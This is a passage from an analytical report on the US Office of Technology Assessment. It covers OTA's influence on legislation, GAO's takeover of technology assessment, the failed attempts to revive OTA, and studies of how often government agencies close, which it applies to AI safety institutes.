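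Congress did not legislate until 1990, when it amended the Clean Air Act. Blair recalls that in the late 1980s the House's energy committee and the Senate's environment committee had many questions about the trade-offs. Staff from both parties could ask OTA to model, for instance, whether a provision would affect a particular state. Senator Ted Stevens called this OTA's "shared staff" feature. Such help is likely to affect a bill, because senators negotiating over the cost of pollution controls want to know what the controls will cost in their own state.

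Blair worked for OTA, but some evidence comes from outside it. In a March 1988 Congressional Budget Office analysis of the acid-rain provisions of a Senate bill, Chupka (1988) thanked an OTA analyst, Robert Friedman, for "valuable assistance". This acknowledgement, written at the time by another agency, is good evidence that OTA took part. Chupka also noted that OTA and the Congressional Research Service had received similar requests, so Congress was asking at least three of its own agencies about the same bill. The Energy Information Administration, an executive agency, claims that its own analysis of the acid-rain provisions "helped Congress finalize the amendments". All these agencies may have helped, and the evidence does not separate OTA's contribution from the others'.

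### Electricity

There is less evidence that OTA influenced electricity deregulation. Its 1989 study reassured John Dingell's committee that the industry could survive more competition. The Energy Policy Act of 1992 then opened the wholesale market by making it easier for independent generators to sell power over other companies' lines. Blair says that Congress "benefited enormously" from the study and that the industry developed as OTA had said it could.

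The order of events fits Blair's account, but it would also fit one in which OTA played no part. A few utilities were already asking for competition, and independent generators stood to gain from it. The study more likely removed an objection to competition than created the demand for it. This kind of influence leaves almost no trace in a law, because laws don't list the disasters that legislators have stopped worrying about. The case for OTA's influence depends largely on Blair, who ran its energy programme and has an interest in the programme's reputation.

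### A French law and a German report

The French parliament's office, OPECST, is a much clearer case. In February 1990 Michel Rocard's government suspended its search for an underground site for long-lived nuclear waste, after protests at the drilling sites. OPECST took up the subject and chose Christian Bataille, a Socialist deputy, to write the report, which he finished in December 1990. A law of 30 December 1991, still called the Bataille law in France, followed his main proposals. It ordered fifteen years of research into three ways of dealing with the waste, set up an expert commission to evaluate the research, and left the choice to a later parliament.

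Bataille also steered the bill through the National Assembly as its rapporteur, the member who reports on a bill for the responsible committee. Because the analyst and the drafter were, unusually, the same person, the report's influence on the law is easy to trace. How much of that influence to credit to OPECST is less clear, since the government needed a way out of a deadlock and a respected deputy from its own party might have negotiated much the same law without OPECST. But OPECST gave him a mandate from both chambers and public hearings where opponents could speak, which may have made the compromise easier to accept.

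In 2011, the German Bundestag published a study by its technology assessment office on the effects of a long and widespread power cut. Ganzevles and van Est include the study's history as a case study. The office did a preliminary study, then the main one, and discussed the draft with the members responsible for technology assessment in each parliamentary group. The research committee then presented the results at a public meeting. The study concluded that supplies of essential goods would begin to fail within days, and German emergency planners still refer to it. Its use is well documented, but no particular law can be traced to it. It mainly affected what officials knew and how seriously they took the danger.

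### Lie detectors

In 1988 Congress restricted the use of lie detectors, or polygraphs, five years after OTA reviewed the evidence for them. On 3 February 1983 the chairman of the House Government Operations Committee, Jack Brooks, and its senior Republican, Frank Horton, asked OTA whether the tests were scientifically valid. That March President Reagan authorised agencies investigating leaks to make employees take a test, and the Defense Department drafted rules for testing people with access to highly classified information.

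The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) published its answer, *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing*, in November 1983. It could work this fast because it reviewed existing research and left aside privacy, ethics and whether the tests were useful. The government carried out about 23,000 tests in 1982, more than three times as many as in 1973. OTA found meaningful but qualified evidence of validity only for investigations of specific crimes. It found just four relevant studies on screening staff, all with serious limitations. It concluded that the research supported "no overall measure or single, simple judgment" of the tests' validity, because so much depended on the examiner, the questions and the purpose.

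The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 restricted testing by private employers but left the government free to continue, even though government testing was what the committee had asked OTA to study. OTA's finding on screening was still relevant to the Act, because if the evidence did not support screening people for secret work, it hardly supported screening applicants for a job in a shop.

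The law also took several attempts. At a hearing on a 1985 bill, a hotel company and trade associations of jewellers and drug wholesalers testified, as did the polygraph examiners' association, whose journal printed their statements (Polygraph (1985)). In 1986 the House voted to exempt several industries, including private security and nursing homes. The House debated a new bill on 4 November 1987 (Congressional Record, *Employee Polygraph Protection Act* (1987)). Alan Wheat, a Democrat from Missouri, opened by telling members that, according to OTA's studies, the tests were "no better than 85 percent reliable". Opponents replied that employers needed the tests to combat theft and that the government itself would keep using them. Steve Gunderson, a Republican from Wisconsin, objected that 41 states had already passed their own laws.

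### What a citation proves

Wheat's remark is weak evidence that OTA influenced the bill, although a citation count would record it as a success because it named the office at the start of the debate and the bill became law. The House Government Operations Committee had already concluded in 1965 and again in 1976 that the evidence for the tests was inadequate, and most states had also acted. Wheat may well have supported the bill for other reasons and quoted OTA because its findings supported his position. He also misreported those findings, presenting an overall figure to the House as OTA's when the office had declined to give one.

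Suppose OTA told a committee in a memorandum that one provision of acid rain legislation would raise electricity bills steeply in Ohio, and the committee dropped the provision before the legislation reached the floor. OTA would have changed the law, but neither the text nor the debate would mention it. A citation count would miss this influence but include Wheat's misquotation.

Measuring OTA's contribution to the 1988 law would require knowing what the same Congress, under the same lobbying and presidential directive, would have done without OTA's report. Nobody can observe that, though some evidence would come close. Drafts of the bill from before and after November 1983 might show a change that matched OTA's findings, and dated letters between the office and the committee might explain it. Researchers could also ask members who changed their minds why they did so, preferably soon afterwards.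 Another comparison is how quickly states restricted the tests before and after 1983. If the pace was the same, the movement probably did not need OTA. A faster pace after 1983 would be weaker evidence in OTA's favour, because Reagan's directive had drawn attention to the tests in the same year.

The most convincing way to measure influence is to give information to some legislators, chosen at random, and withhold it from others. Adam Zelizer, in an interview with the political scientist Matt Grossmann, discussed experiments he ran this way with policy briefings in an American state legislature. Such experiments can show whether legislators who receive a briefing are more likely to support a bill, and whether their colleagues follow them. But they suit a short briefing on a minor bill better than a two-year study. OTA delivered its finished reports to Congress and the public at the same time,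 as The Scientist noted when the office closed, so there were no uninformed legislators to serve as a comparison group.

### Knowledge, attitudes and action

Because laws are rare and have many causes, European practitioners have looked for effects that occur earlier. The EU-funded TAMI project (Technology Assessment in Europe: Between Method and Impact), which published its results in 2004, divided the effects of an assessment into three kinds: it can increase knowledge, shape attitudes or lead to action. TAMI also separated the scientific, social and political sides of an issue, which makes nine combinations:

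| Side of the issue | Knowledge | Attitudes | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific and technical | Options and consequences become known | The subject gets onto the agenda | Debate or research takes a new direction |
| Social | Conflicts between groups become visible | Opponents begin to talk | New ways of deciding, such as public consultation |
| Political | Existing policies are examined | The policy debate changes | A decision, including a new law |

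A new law fits only one of the scheme's nine categories. Under this scheme, the French report on nuclear waste led to action, while the German study of power cuts mainly affected knowledge and attitudes. If Blair is right, OTA's electricity study changed the attitude of a committee that had been hearing predictions of collapse.

The scheme is useful because it makes an office specify what it claims to have changed. It also makes success easier to claim, since almost any competent report increases somebody's knowledge. Attribution remains a problem, for changes of attitude as much as for laws. A researcher still has to find out, usually by asking the legislators, whether they would have changed their minds anyway.

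### Asking legislators and their staff

The best independent evidence on OTA comes from *Congress and Policy Analysis* (Whiteman 1997). Whiteman followed 92 congressional "enterprises" (members or committees together with their staff) as they looked for information on one of four issues in the 1985–86 Congress. He used 318 interviews, two questionnaires and some direct observation. Because he started from the offices' search for information and not from OTA's reports, he was less likely to exaggerate OTA's importance. He found that staff knew and used more policy analysis than most earlier studies had suggested, and that OTA's work had a "very significant place" in the information networks of the issues it had studied. This finding does not cover issues that OTA had not studied.

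However, Congress can use analysis without being influenced by it. Weiss (1989), in *Congressional committees as users of analysis*, interviewed committee staff and found that they used analysis mainly for political advantage. They also took it seriously as a warning of problems and as guidance on particular questions, but seldom used it to rethink an issue. They valued information more when they knew its source and understood the source's political motives. By this account, Wheat's and Dingell's uses of OTA were typical.

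Political scientists have generally doubted that analysis affects decisions. Patashnik and Peck (2014), in *Can Congress Do Policy Analysis?*, report that empirical studies, including an earlier one by Whiteman, have uniformly found that analysis has little independent impact on what Congress decides. Congress could still use analysis heavily, since a member can know a report well and vote as he would have without it. Patashnik and Peck think the usual test is too strict because it treats policy analysis as acquiring knowledge and ignores other steps, such as defining the problem or persuading the public. Their objection is fair, but it makes influence harder to measure. Their own survey of 162 policy analysts around Washington, about three-quarters of them on the left, records how experts rate Congress rather than what Congress used.

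Between 2014 and 2017, Britain's POST studied the use of research in Parliament, including its own impact. The study combined surveys, interviews, case studies and document analysis, and covered MPs, peers, MPs' staff and parliamentary staff, according to POST's *Evaluating the use of evidence*. Kenny, Rose and colleagues reported the results in *The Role of Research in the UK Parliament* (2017). According to the summary in Cactus Global's *Politics and policy*, only 21 per cent of MPs and 19 per cent of MPs' staff reported using POST, while 78 per cent used the House of Commons Library. Those who used POST rated it highly.

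The figure is more credible for being unflattering, since POST's staff and a former director helped write the report. But it measures whether people remember using POST, which can miss indirect use. A librarian may draw on a POST briefing to answer an MP who never learns where the answer came from. For *How researchers in UK Parliament engage with academic research*, Maisuria surveyed and interviewed the House of Commons' research staff, who work at this intermediate stage. Such studies are still uncommon. Rose, Kenny and colleagues (2020) observe in *Improving the use of evidence in legislatures* that few scholars of evidence and policy have studied legislatures at all.

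### Does influence protect an office?

Supporters of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) were sure that it influenced legislation. In OTA's last *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996), Amo Houghton credited it with a part in the debates on the Clean Air Act, the Superfund programme for cleaning up toxic waste, and the Energy Security Act of 1980, and said that one study on climate change had helped Congress evaluate more than 131 bills. Edward Kennedy wrote that OTA's impact on legislation was "far out of proportion" to its cost. Both men had tried to save OTA and wrote these tributes as it was closing, and a study can help Congress evaluate bills without changing any of them. The Scientist wrote more cautiously that an OTA report only "occasionally" had a clear, identifiable impact. But even allowing for the supporters' loyalty, and given Whiteman's independent findings, OTA almost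 certainly influenced some important laws.

POST survived although only about a fifth of MPs said they used it. This figure is not directly comparable with Whiteman's for OTA, because Whiteman asked about issues that OTA had studied, while POST's survey covered MPs in general. Most members of Congress dealt so little with OTA that a survey of all of them in 1994 might have produced a figure no better than POST's. POST's case shows that an office can survive with modest use, but the figures do not establish that POST had less influence than OTA for its size, or that influence gives no protection.

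A better explanation of OTA's fate is that the people it influenced were not the people who decided its budget. A report can change a law by convincing a few committee staff while they are writing it, but those staff cannot save an office's funding. *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary, 1995) quotes Jack Gibbons, OTA's former director, on part of the difficulty: "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." He was talking about neutrality, and supporters told Leary that both sides in floor debates often quoted OTA's reports. A member of Congress who finds support in a report may be pleased with it, but has little reason to defend the office that wrote it if the report helped the other side just as much.

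An office can also make enemies by influencing legislation. The Scientist cited missile defence as a clear example of OTA's impact, but this was also the subject that had most damaged OTA's standing among Republicans. The acid-rain modelling was politically safer because both parties could use it in negotiations, but it left OTA with less evidence of its influence to show members who had not taken part.

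A general wish for expertise does not turn into votes either. By 2016, Congress had left OTA without money for twenty years. In a survey of senior congressional staff that year, reported by the Brennan Center, 81 per cent called access to high-quality, nonpartisan expertise "very important", but only 24 per cent were "very satisfied" with what they had.

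## What replaced the closed US office

When Congress closed OTA, the House Appropriations Committee wrote that other agencies, such as the Congressional Research Service or GAO, would take over any functions that "must be retained". Some senators doubted this. Daniel Inouye, a Democrat from Hawaii, predicted that the other congressional agencies would face smaller budgets, more duties or both, and would find OTA's specialised work extremely difficult. Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican on OTA's governing board, said that only 4 per cent of GAO's staff had doctorates, against 58 per cent of OTA's, and that GAO had relied on OTA for the technical parts of its own studies (Duffany, 2025, *Bring back the OTA*).

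### The Research Service and the National Academies

The Congressional Research Service never took up technology assessment, and Congress never told it to. In 1999 the Service broke up the science division that Packard had named as a substitute for OTA and moved many of the analysts into units for energy, health, defence and other fields. Its managers believed this made their advice more comprehensive, but Peter Blair thought it seriously weakened the Service's ability to cover science policy.

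Congress briefly sought more reports from the National Academies, the private body that includes the National Academy of Sciences. By Blair's count, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, Congress requested or mandated 59 Academies reports in 1997–98, compared with an average of about 22 per two-year Congress. By 2001–02 the number had fallen back to the average.

Nobody has established why. Congress may have wanted less advice or had less money for it, or the reports may not have suited its needs. The Academies' slowness was probably one reason. Blair, by then a senior manager there, told a House committee in 2006 that a study took 18 months on average, after six to nine months of contract negotiations with a federal agency. A committee that had found OTA too slow would have waited even longer. He also said the Academies were less well equipped to weigh the policy implications of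 different choices, which had been OTA's speciality.

### GAO's slow start

GAO's technology assessment began with a pilot study. In 2001 House and Senate negotiators told GAO to spend up to $500,000 of its budget on the study but didn't name a subject. Three senators asked about technology for border control, and GAO chose biometrics, the identification of people by physical traits such as fingerprints. It consulted 35 outside experts at two meetings arranged through the National Academies and published the report in November 2002.

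For several years afterwards, Congress praised GAO but gave it little money for technology assessment. In 2004 the House rejected an amendment that would have added $30 million for a technology assessment centre at GAO. The Senate Appropriations Committee restricted future assessments to subjects that both chambers' leaders supported. Congress finally agreed on $2.5 million for 2008. GAO published 16 assessments between 2002 and 2019, fewer than the number of reports OTA had published in a single year. It published none from 2006 to 2009 or from 2012 to 2014.

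Congress has also never written this task into law. It steers GAO through the committee reports that accompany its yearly spending bills, so it could end the work with as little notice as when it started.

### A larger team and an outside review

In 2018 Congress told GAO to plan a more prominent office, and in January 2019 GAO announced its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team. The team started with 49 people, and GAO planned to expand it to 70 by that autumn and eventually to between 100 and 140, depending on how much work Congress requested. The upper figure is close to OTA's ceiling of 143. But the team also audits federal science programmes and writes guides on subjects such as cost estimates, so only some of its staff do what OTA did.

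In September 2025 GAO said it had published close to 40 assessments since 2019, or about six a year, compared with fewer than one a year before. It had also begun a yearly report on emerging technologies that could affect Americans within ten years. Its work on AI includes a general assessment from March 2018, one on machine learning in drug development from December 2019, and a two-page "Spotlight" on AI agents from September 2025. Spotlights quickly explain the basics to members of Congress. The format addresses the old complaint about slowness, but two pages leave little room for comparing policy options.

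Congress had meanwhile asked the National Academy of Public Administration, a non-profit that studies how government works, whether Congress needed a separate office. The Academy's review, delivered in October 2019, found that Congress needed more expertise but was becoming less able to use it, with 38 per cent fewer committee staff in 2015 than in 1981. The review recommended strengthening GAO and the Research Service, and creating a congressional science adviser to help committees hire specialists and scan for coming issues.

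The reviewers did not evaluate reviving OTA, because they thought Congress had made clear over two decades that it wanted GAO to do the work. One of them, Michael McCord, told a House committee that reviving OTA would not be a terrible idea, but that he doubted support would last for something Congress had "consistently" chosen not to do. His doubt is reasonable as a forecast, but it is a weak answer to Congress's question, because Congress had commissioned the reviewers to help it decide what to do, and they treated its past inaction as evidence of what it wanted.

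### GAO's own troubles

Since 2025 the team's future has depended on a dispute between GAO and the Trump administration that is unrelated to technology. GAO rules on whether presidents have unlawfully withheld money that Congress appropriated, and it has repeatedly ruled against the administration. Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026) reports one such finding, on $810 million for health, education and other programmes. The White House budget office disputes GAO's authority over the administration.

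In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting GAO's budget by 49 per cent. Gene Dodaro, who then led GAO, warned that it would lose 63 per cent of its staff, end all technical assistance to Congress and reduce investment in science and technology. The cut did not become law. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee proposed a 25 per cent cut and a ban on GAO suing over withheld funds without Congress's permission. *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (Heller, 2026) reports that Senate Republicans instead drafted a budget of $860 million, nearly 6 per cent more than in 2026. On 8 December the two chambers' appropriators released a joint text that gave GAO $861 million. *Appropriators Offer Much Stronger Leg Branch Bill in CR* (Nehls, 2026) says this was the second year running that the Senate's support for GAO had prevailed.

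GAO's independence is less secure than its budget. Dodaro retired in 2025, and an acting head has led the agency since. On 16 November 2026, President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the same White House budget office, for the 15-year term. Rosenberg (2026), in *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role*, explains that the choice matters because GAO's head can sue the administration for withholding funds, and a 2025 Supreme Court ruling suggested that nobody else may be able to. By law, a bipartisan panel of legislators recommends at least three candidates to the president, but that process broke down (Krawzak, 2026, *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down*).

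A Senate committee has since advanced the nomination. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican from North Carolina, has kept it out of a group vote on nominees, according to *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee* (Heckman, 2026). Tillis had earlier sponsored two bills to revive OTA.

In 1972 Jack Brooks persuaded the House to keep the president's appointees off OTA's governing board. When Congress later gave the work to GAO, it put technology assessment under an official the president nominates. Being part of a larger agency protects a small office from being cut as a symbol, as OTA was, but it also exposes the office to the agency's disputes. GAO has powerful defenders in the Senate, but they mostly want to protect Congress's control of spending. A head of GAO who wanted to please them could keep the audits and let technology assessment shrink.

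### What critics miss in GAO's version

Much of the criticism is about GAO's culture. A 2018 *Washington Post* editorial argued that GAO was built around audits and investigations and lacked a large permanent staff of experts whom legislators could get to know. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, found few policy options in GAO's reports and thought its informal advice to members needed reform. Both judgements predate most of the team's work.

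GAO says it has grown into the role. Its chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, told Duffany that its products and services now "meet almost any congressional S&T need". The figures support him on volume and speed, but they have no bearing on Grassley's point in 1995 that GAO had no equivalent of OTA's governing board. Daniel Schuman, who runs the American Governance Institute and has long campaigned for a stronger Congress, wants an assessment office with its own budget line and close ties to members. A separate budget line would keep the office's money from being spent on audits, but having one also made OTA so easy to remove.

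### Attempts to bring OTA back

The Congressional Research Service found no bill to revive OTA in the first two full Congresses after the closure. Since 2001 members have tried repeatedly:

| Year | Proposal | Sum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, 2003 | Bills by Rush Holt, a New Jersey Democrat | $20 million a year | No vote |
| 2007 | Part of an energy bill by Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican | $25 million a year | No vote |
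| 2011, 2014 | Holt's amendments to spending bills | $2.5 million each | Rejected |
| 2016, 2017, 2018 | Amendments by Mark Takano, a California Democrat | $2.5 million in 2016 and 2017 | Rejected, by 179 to 223 in 2016 |
| 2016, 2018 | Resolutions by Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, endorsing revival | None | No vote |
| 2019 | House spending bill for 2020 | $6 million | Passed the House, left out of the final law |
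| 2019–2024 | Bills to reform OTA and rename it the Congressional Office of Technology | None specified | Introduced in three Congresses, not passed |
| May 2025 | Letter from 34 House Democrats to appropriators | $6 million | Not funded |
| October 2026 | New version of the renaming bill | None specified | Introduced |

A House committee on modernising Congress also recommended a restructured OTA, but the resolution the House passed in March 2020 left that recommendation out.

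The sums proposed shrank as the attempts failed. OTA's last full budget was worth $33.4 million in 2018 prices, so $6 million would have paid for an office less than a fifth of the size. Holt and Takano also had to propose where to take the money from, and they usually chose funds for the Capitol's buildings. Members therefore had to weigh building repairs against an office that few of them remembered.

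The October 2026 bill has four Democratic sponsors and one Republican, Jay Obernolte of California. Will (2026) reports in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* that the bill would require the office to answer questions within two weeks and to coordinate with GAO and the Research Service. Experts on leave from universities or industry could serve for up to a year. In the Office of Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), one sponsor, Sean Casten of Illinois, says he wants the office because he trusts his own judgement on energy technologies, but not on cybersecurity or on gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population.

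### Why revival keeps failing

The legal obstacle to reviving OTA is small. An appropriation might be enough, though the Research Service suggests that Congress state plainly that it wants the office back, because the 1995 spending law spoke of OTA's "abolition". There is a precedent in the Administrative Conference of the United States, a small body that advises federal agencies on their procedures. Congress stopped funding it in the same year as OTA and revived it in 2009 with $1.5 million.

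Party control does not explain the failure either. Democrats did not restore OTA when they held both chambers from 2007 to 2010 and again in 2021 and 2022. In 2007 the Democratic-led Senate Appropriations Committee said it had decided against a separate office "owing to budget constraints" and that GAO's style of work already met the need. It recommended $750,000 and four posts at GAO instead. Republicans have cast doubt on OTA's neutrality for decades, and the Senate they controlled in 2019 did not accept the House's $6 million.

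GAO has made the old charge of duplication much stronger. In 1995 Packard could point only to agencies that might take over OTA's work, but GAO now has a team that has been doing it for years. Each improvement at GAO, including those that OTA's supporters asked for, weakens the case for a second office. The new bill also faces the charge of duplication, because the Research Service already gives members quick answers to their questions. To avoid duplication, a revived OTA would have to do the long studies that made members complain of delay.

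OTA also still lacks a constituency. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), which favours revival, warns that a new office will last only if members use it from the start. The 2019 bill was meant to ensure this by letting any member request a study. But interest in the House has been low and fell for years. Holt's first bill had 87 cosponsors, the 2019 bill 51, and its two successors 31 and 11. Cosponsor counts partly reflect how hard a sponsor recruits, but a cause with active public support would be unlikely to lose so many.

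Meanwhile, the people and habits that made OTA useful are gone. The first OTA took most of a decade to earn both parties' trust. A new one would have to earn it over a similar period with a fraction of the money. If it relied on one-year appointments, its staff would also leave about when they had learned how Congress works.

Opponents of reviving OTA have objections beyond duplication. The R Street Institute, which wants OTA back, listed them in 2018: the cost, the embarrassment of reversing a decision, the suspicion of liberal bias, and the fear that another expert bureaucracy would encourage more government intervention. Another objection is that Congress has plenty of advice but too few people to absorb it. Harvard's Belfer Center called Congress "one of the most advised bodies in the world" in 2019. On this view, $6 million would do more good if committees spent it on their own specialists,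 who would be present when members wrote a bill.

That argument is better than the one about cost, and the fall in committee staff supports it. But committee specialists work for a chair or a senior minority member, so they cannot easily produce an account that both parties will accept. The Belfer Center itself concluded that Congress needed both more staff and a new science office.

AI has made Senator Bartlett's 1963 complaint more urgent for OTA's supporters. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) describes AI companies' lobbyists offering draft bills to legislators who lack the expertise to judge them. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, and Kinzler's *Revive the Office of Technology Assessment* (2026) urges the new majority to restart OTA under the old law. The October bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Nehls's detailed summary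 of the December spending text lists large increases for members' and committees' staff but does not mention OTA.

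## How often units inside the executive are closed, and what protects them

Most AI safety institutes are part of the executive, where a minister or department head can often close a unit without a legislative vote. Only a handful of technology assessment offices have closed, and parliaments made nearly all of those decisions. But political scientists have counted hundreds of closures in the American and British executives, enough to estimate how often units close and which features are associated with survival.

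### A yearly risk

These studies estimate a hazard rate, the chance that a unit closes in a given year if it has survived so far. Suppose 100 units face a constant hazard of 3 per cent a year. Three close in the first year, and 3 per cent of the remaining 97 close in the second, which leaves about 94. After 20 years, about 54 per cent (0.97^20) are still open. At 6 per cent a year, about 29 per cent would last that long.

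A constant closure rate is useful as an average, but it is unrealistic. It would mean that a unit is as likely to close in its first year as in its thirtieth, and that elections and new ministers do not affect the risk of closure.

### American agencies

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) used the official *United States Government Manual* to follow 426 American agencies founded from 1946 onwards, and found that 251 of them, including OTA, had closed by the end of 1997. That is 59 per cent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, although Lewis's article gives 62. His main analysis covers 6,477 agency-years (one agency in one year), so an agency's average chance of closing in a given year was about 3.9 per cent. Many observers had previously thought that agencies hardly ever close. In 1976 Herbert Kaufman found that only 27 of the 421 American agencies he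 examined had done so, but his sample favoured durable agencies because it left out every one that had opened after 1923 and closed before 1973.

Lewis used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much each condition multiplies the yearly risk of closure without assuming how that risk changes with age. Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to close in a given year as those the executive created. For example, if executive-created agencies closed at a rate of 5 per cent a year and statutory ones at 2.5 per cent, 36 per cent of the executive-created agencies and 60 per cent of the statutory ones would still be open after 20 years.

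Lewis explains that statutory agencies are harder for a president to abolish and more easily win supporters on congressional committees. Part of the difference in survival may instead come from the broad support an agency needs to get a statute in the first place, which might have protected it even without one.

Party politics mattered about as much as legal form. The risk of closure was about 67 per cent higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency was founded. It was also about twice as high when one party held both the White House and Congress, since an agency's defenders then seldom controlled either. The risk rose most, more than tripling, when an agency founded under one party's full control later faced full control by the other.

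Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, used the same data to study how the risk of closure changes with an agency's age. They argued that politicians learn about an agency mainly from rare events such as scandals, and wait for more evidence before closing it because closure is costly and hard to undo. The risk should therefore start low, rise as bad news comes in, and fall once most of the weak agencies have been closed. This differs from the usual view that agencies grow steadily safer as they gain allies.

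Among the 398 agencies left after excluding temporary bodies, the risk of closure peaked at around five years. Statistical tests rejected a constant closure rate. In a model that estimated each year of age separately, the odds of closure in the fifth year were about twice those in the first. That early rise is only just distinguishable from chance, but the later fall is clearer.

They also found fewer closures when the federal deficit was large, although politicians usually defend closures as a way to save money. They attribute this to the upfront cost of closing an agency, which includes severance pay and moving its work elsewhere. The result weakened when they allowed for the number of agencies founded each year, perhaps because governments often close small agencies to merge them into larger ones. The explanation also fits large agencies better than small ones such as OTA, which was cheap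 to close.

OTA's closure does not fit these patterns well. The office was established by statute, was 23 years old, and closed under divided government in a year with a large deficit, all of which are associated with a lower risk of closure. The statute's failure to protect OTA is the easiest to explain, because Congress itself wanted the closure. Lewis also found no reliable difference in risk between agencies with their own budget line, as OTA had, and those without one.

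### British public bodies

In Britain the governing party usually controls Parliament, so a new government meets little resistance if it abolishes bodies its predecessor created. A change of party might therefore be even more dangerous for public bodies there. Greasley and Hanretty (2016) tested this in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, using 723 arm's-length bodies between 1985 and 2008, from utility regulators to the Apple and Pear Research Council. Ministers do not direct arm's-length bodies from day to day.

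Greasley and Hanretty counted 420 endings of British bodies in 5,713 agency-years, about 7.4 per cent a year. If that rate stayed constant, only 22 per cent of such bodies would last 20 years. This figure is not directly comparable with Lewis's, because Greasley and Hanretty counted every merger and replacement as an ending, and about half of their agency-years came from advisory bodies, which Lewis left out.

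The political distance between the founding government and the current one had almost no effect on the risk of closure. Greasley and Hanretty suggest that each party may spare the other's agencies in the hope that its own will be spared later, or that agencies may adapt to new ministers well enough to be left alone. The second explanation is less reassuring for a body that must report unwelcome test results, because the body might survive by reporting fewer of them.

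A body's legal form and purpose did affect its risk of closure. Executive bodies, which usually have their own legal personality, and departments without a minister had a 46 per cent lower risk than advisory bodies. Regulators had about half the risk of bodies that represented consumers or other groups. Greasley and Hanretty expected this because companies invest on the assumption that a regulator will last, and abolishing it makes the government's other promises less believable. Bodies that provided expertise had a risk about a quarter lower, but that difference could be due to chance.

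| Study | Statute or legal form | Age | Change of party | Budget pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | Statute halves the risk | Shape of the risk left open | President of another party raises the risk by 67% | Higher unemployment raises the risk slightly |
| Carpenter and Lewis | Risk 65% lower with a statute than with an executive order | Risk peaks at about five years | President of another party raises the risk by about 60% | Large deficits lower the risk |
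| Greasley and Hanretty | Risk 46% lower for executive than for advisory bodies | Median age at closure ten years | No effect | High debt raises the risk in years three to seven and lowers it before and after |

In October 2010 Britain's new coalition government announced a radical cut in the number of public bodies. O'Leary (2015) found similar results for this cut. Advisory bodies were five times as likely as other types to be listed for abolition or merger. A body's age also affected its likelihood of being listed, but political turnover did not.

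None of this covers Britain's executive agencies, which carry out government tasks closer to ministers. *The politics of agency death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues, 2016) studied the survival of these agencies from 1989 to 2012 and found that ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially when the media were paying attention. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close than others, and replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced. Agencies that depended less on the government's budget were somewhat less likely to close.

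These findings are compatible with Greasley and Hanretty's. A new minister can arrive without a change in the governing party, and has more reason to reshape an agency that answers to him than to reshape a regulator at arm's length.

An AI safety institute inside a ministry resembles an executive agency more than a regulator. It has no regulatory powers, so no industry has invested based on its decisions. Good work may not protect it from a minister who wants a project of his own. The American and British institutes turned three in November 2026, about two years short of the age at which agencies in Carpenter and Lewis's data were most likely to be closed.

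The American institute has faced worse political conditions. It has no statute, and since January 2025 it has worked under a president from the other party, which also controls Congress. Lewis's estimates imply that an opposing president and unified government together more than triple the yearly risk of closure, compared with a friendly president and divided government. Unified government will end when Democrats take over Congress in January 2027.

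### Two foresight offices ordered closed in 2025

The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment was more than fifty years old when the defence secretary ordered it closed. It began in 1973 with an agreement between Henry Kissinger and James Schlesinger, then the secretaries of state and defence, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2025). Its first task was to give the defence secretary independent assessments of the military competition with the Soviet Union. It later looked 20 to 30 years ahead, often with outside contractors.

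Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025) reports that Pete Hegseth signed a memo on 13 March 2025 that reassigned all the Office of Net Assessment's employees and cancelled related contracts. The Pentagon said it intended to rebuild the office in line with its strategic priorities. Bertuca (2025), in *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*, quotes a Pentagon spokesman as saying that the decision would focus resources on "the most pressing national security challenges". A foresight office would find that standard hard to meet, because by definition it studies problems that are not yet pressing.

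The Pentagon has reportedly restored the office since then, with a smaller budget. But *Department of Defense Key Officials* (Office of the Secretary of War Historical Office, 2026), a list updated in August, puts Net Assessment under "Former and Disestablished Positions" and names no current director. The list does not claim to be complete and may be out of date on this point, or the office may have returned without its former rank.

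The Strategic Futures Group belonged to the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates analysis across the US intelligence agencies. About every four years it published *Global Trends*, a report on how the world might change over the next two decades. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that she was dissolving the group as part of a large cut to her office. Her office said the group's draft of the next *Global Trends* broke professional standards of analysis and promoted a political agenda at odds with the president's priorities.

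Hegseth's department cited priorities and efficiency, much as Packard had in 1995, while Gabbard's office alleged bias, an accusation that OTA's opponents had mostly kept out of the floor debate. An outsider cannot check the accusation without reading the draft. But disagreement with the current president's priorities is poor evidence of bias, because a report on the next twenty years that always agreed with them would be of little use.

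In both cases the official who ordered the closure was also the unit's main client or the head of its parent organisation, and nobody else had to agree in advance. CNAS called on the Pentagon to revisit its decision urgently, and members of Congress could hold hearings or write either unit into a future law, but the staff had already received their orders. By contrast, OTA's defenders got several recorded votes, and the Danish repeal needed a bill and a public consultation.

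### Closure in all but name

All the statistical studies count formal endings, so an agency can lose most of its staff, its leaders or its right to publish and still appear in the data as a survivor. Lewis does not treat a change of name as a closure, nor the transfer of a whole agency to another part of government, so the US AI centre's two renamings would not count by themselves. This is sensible, since an agency can do the same work under a new name.

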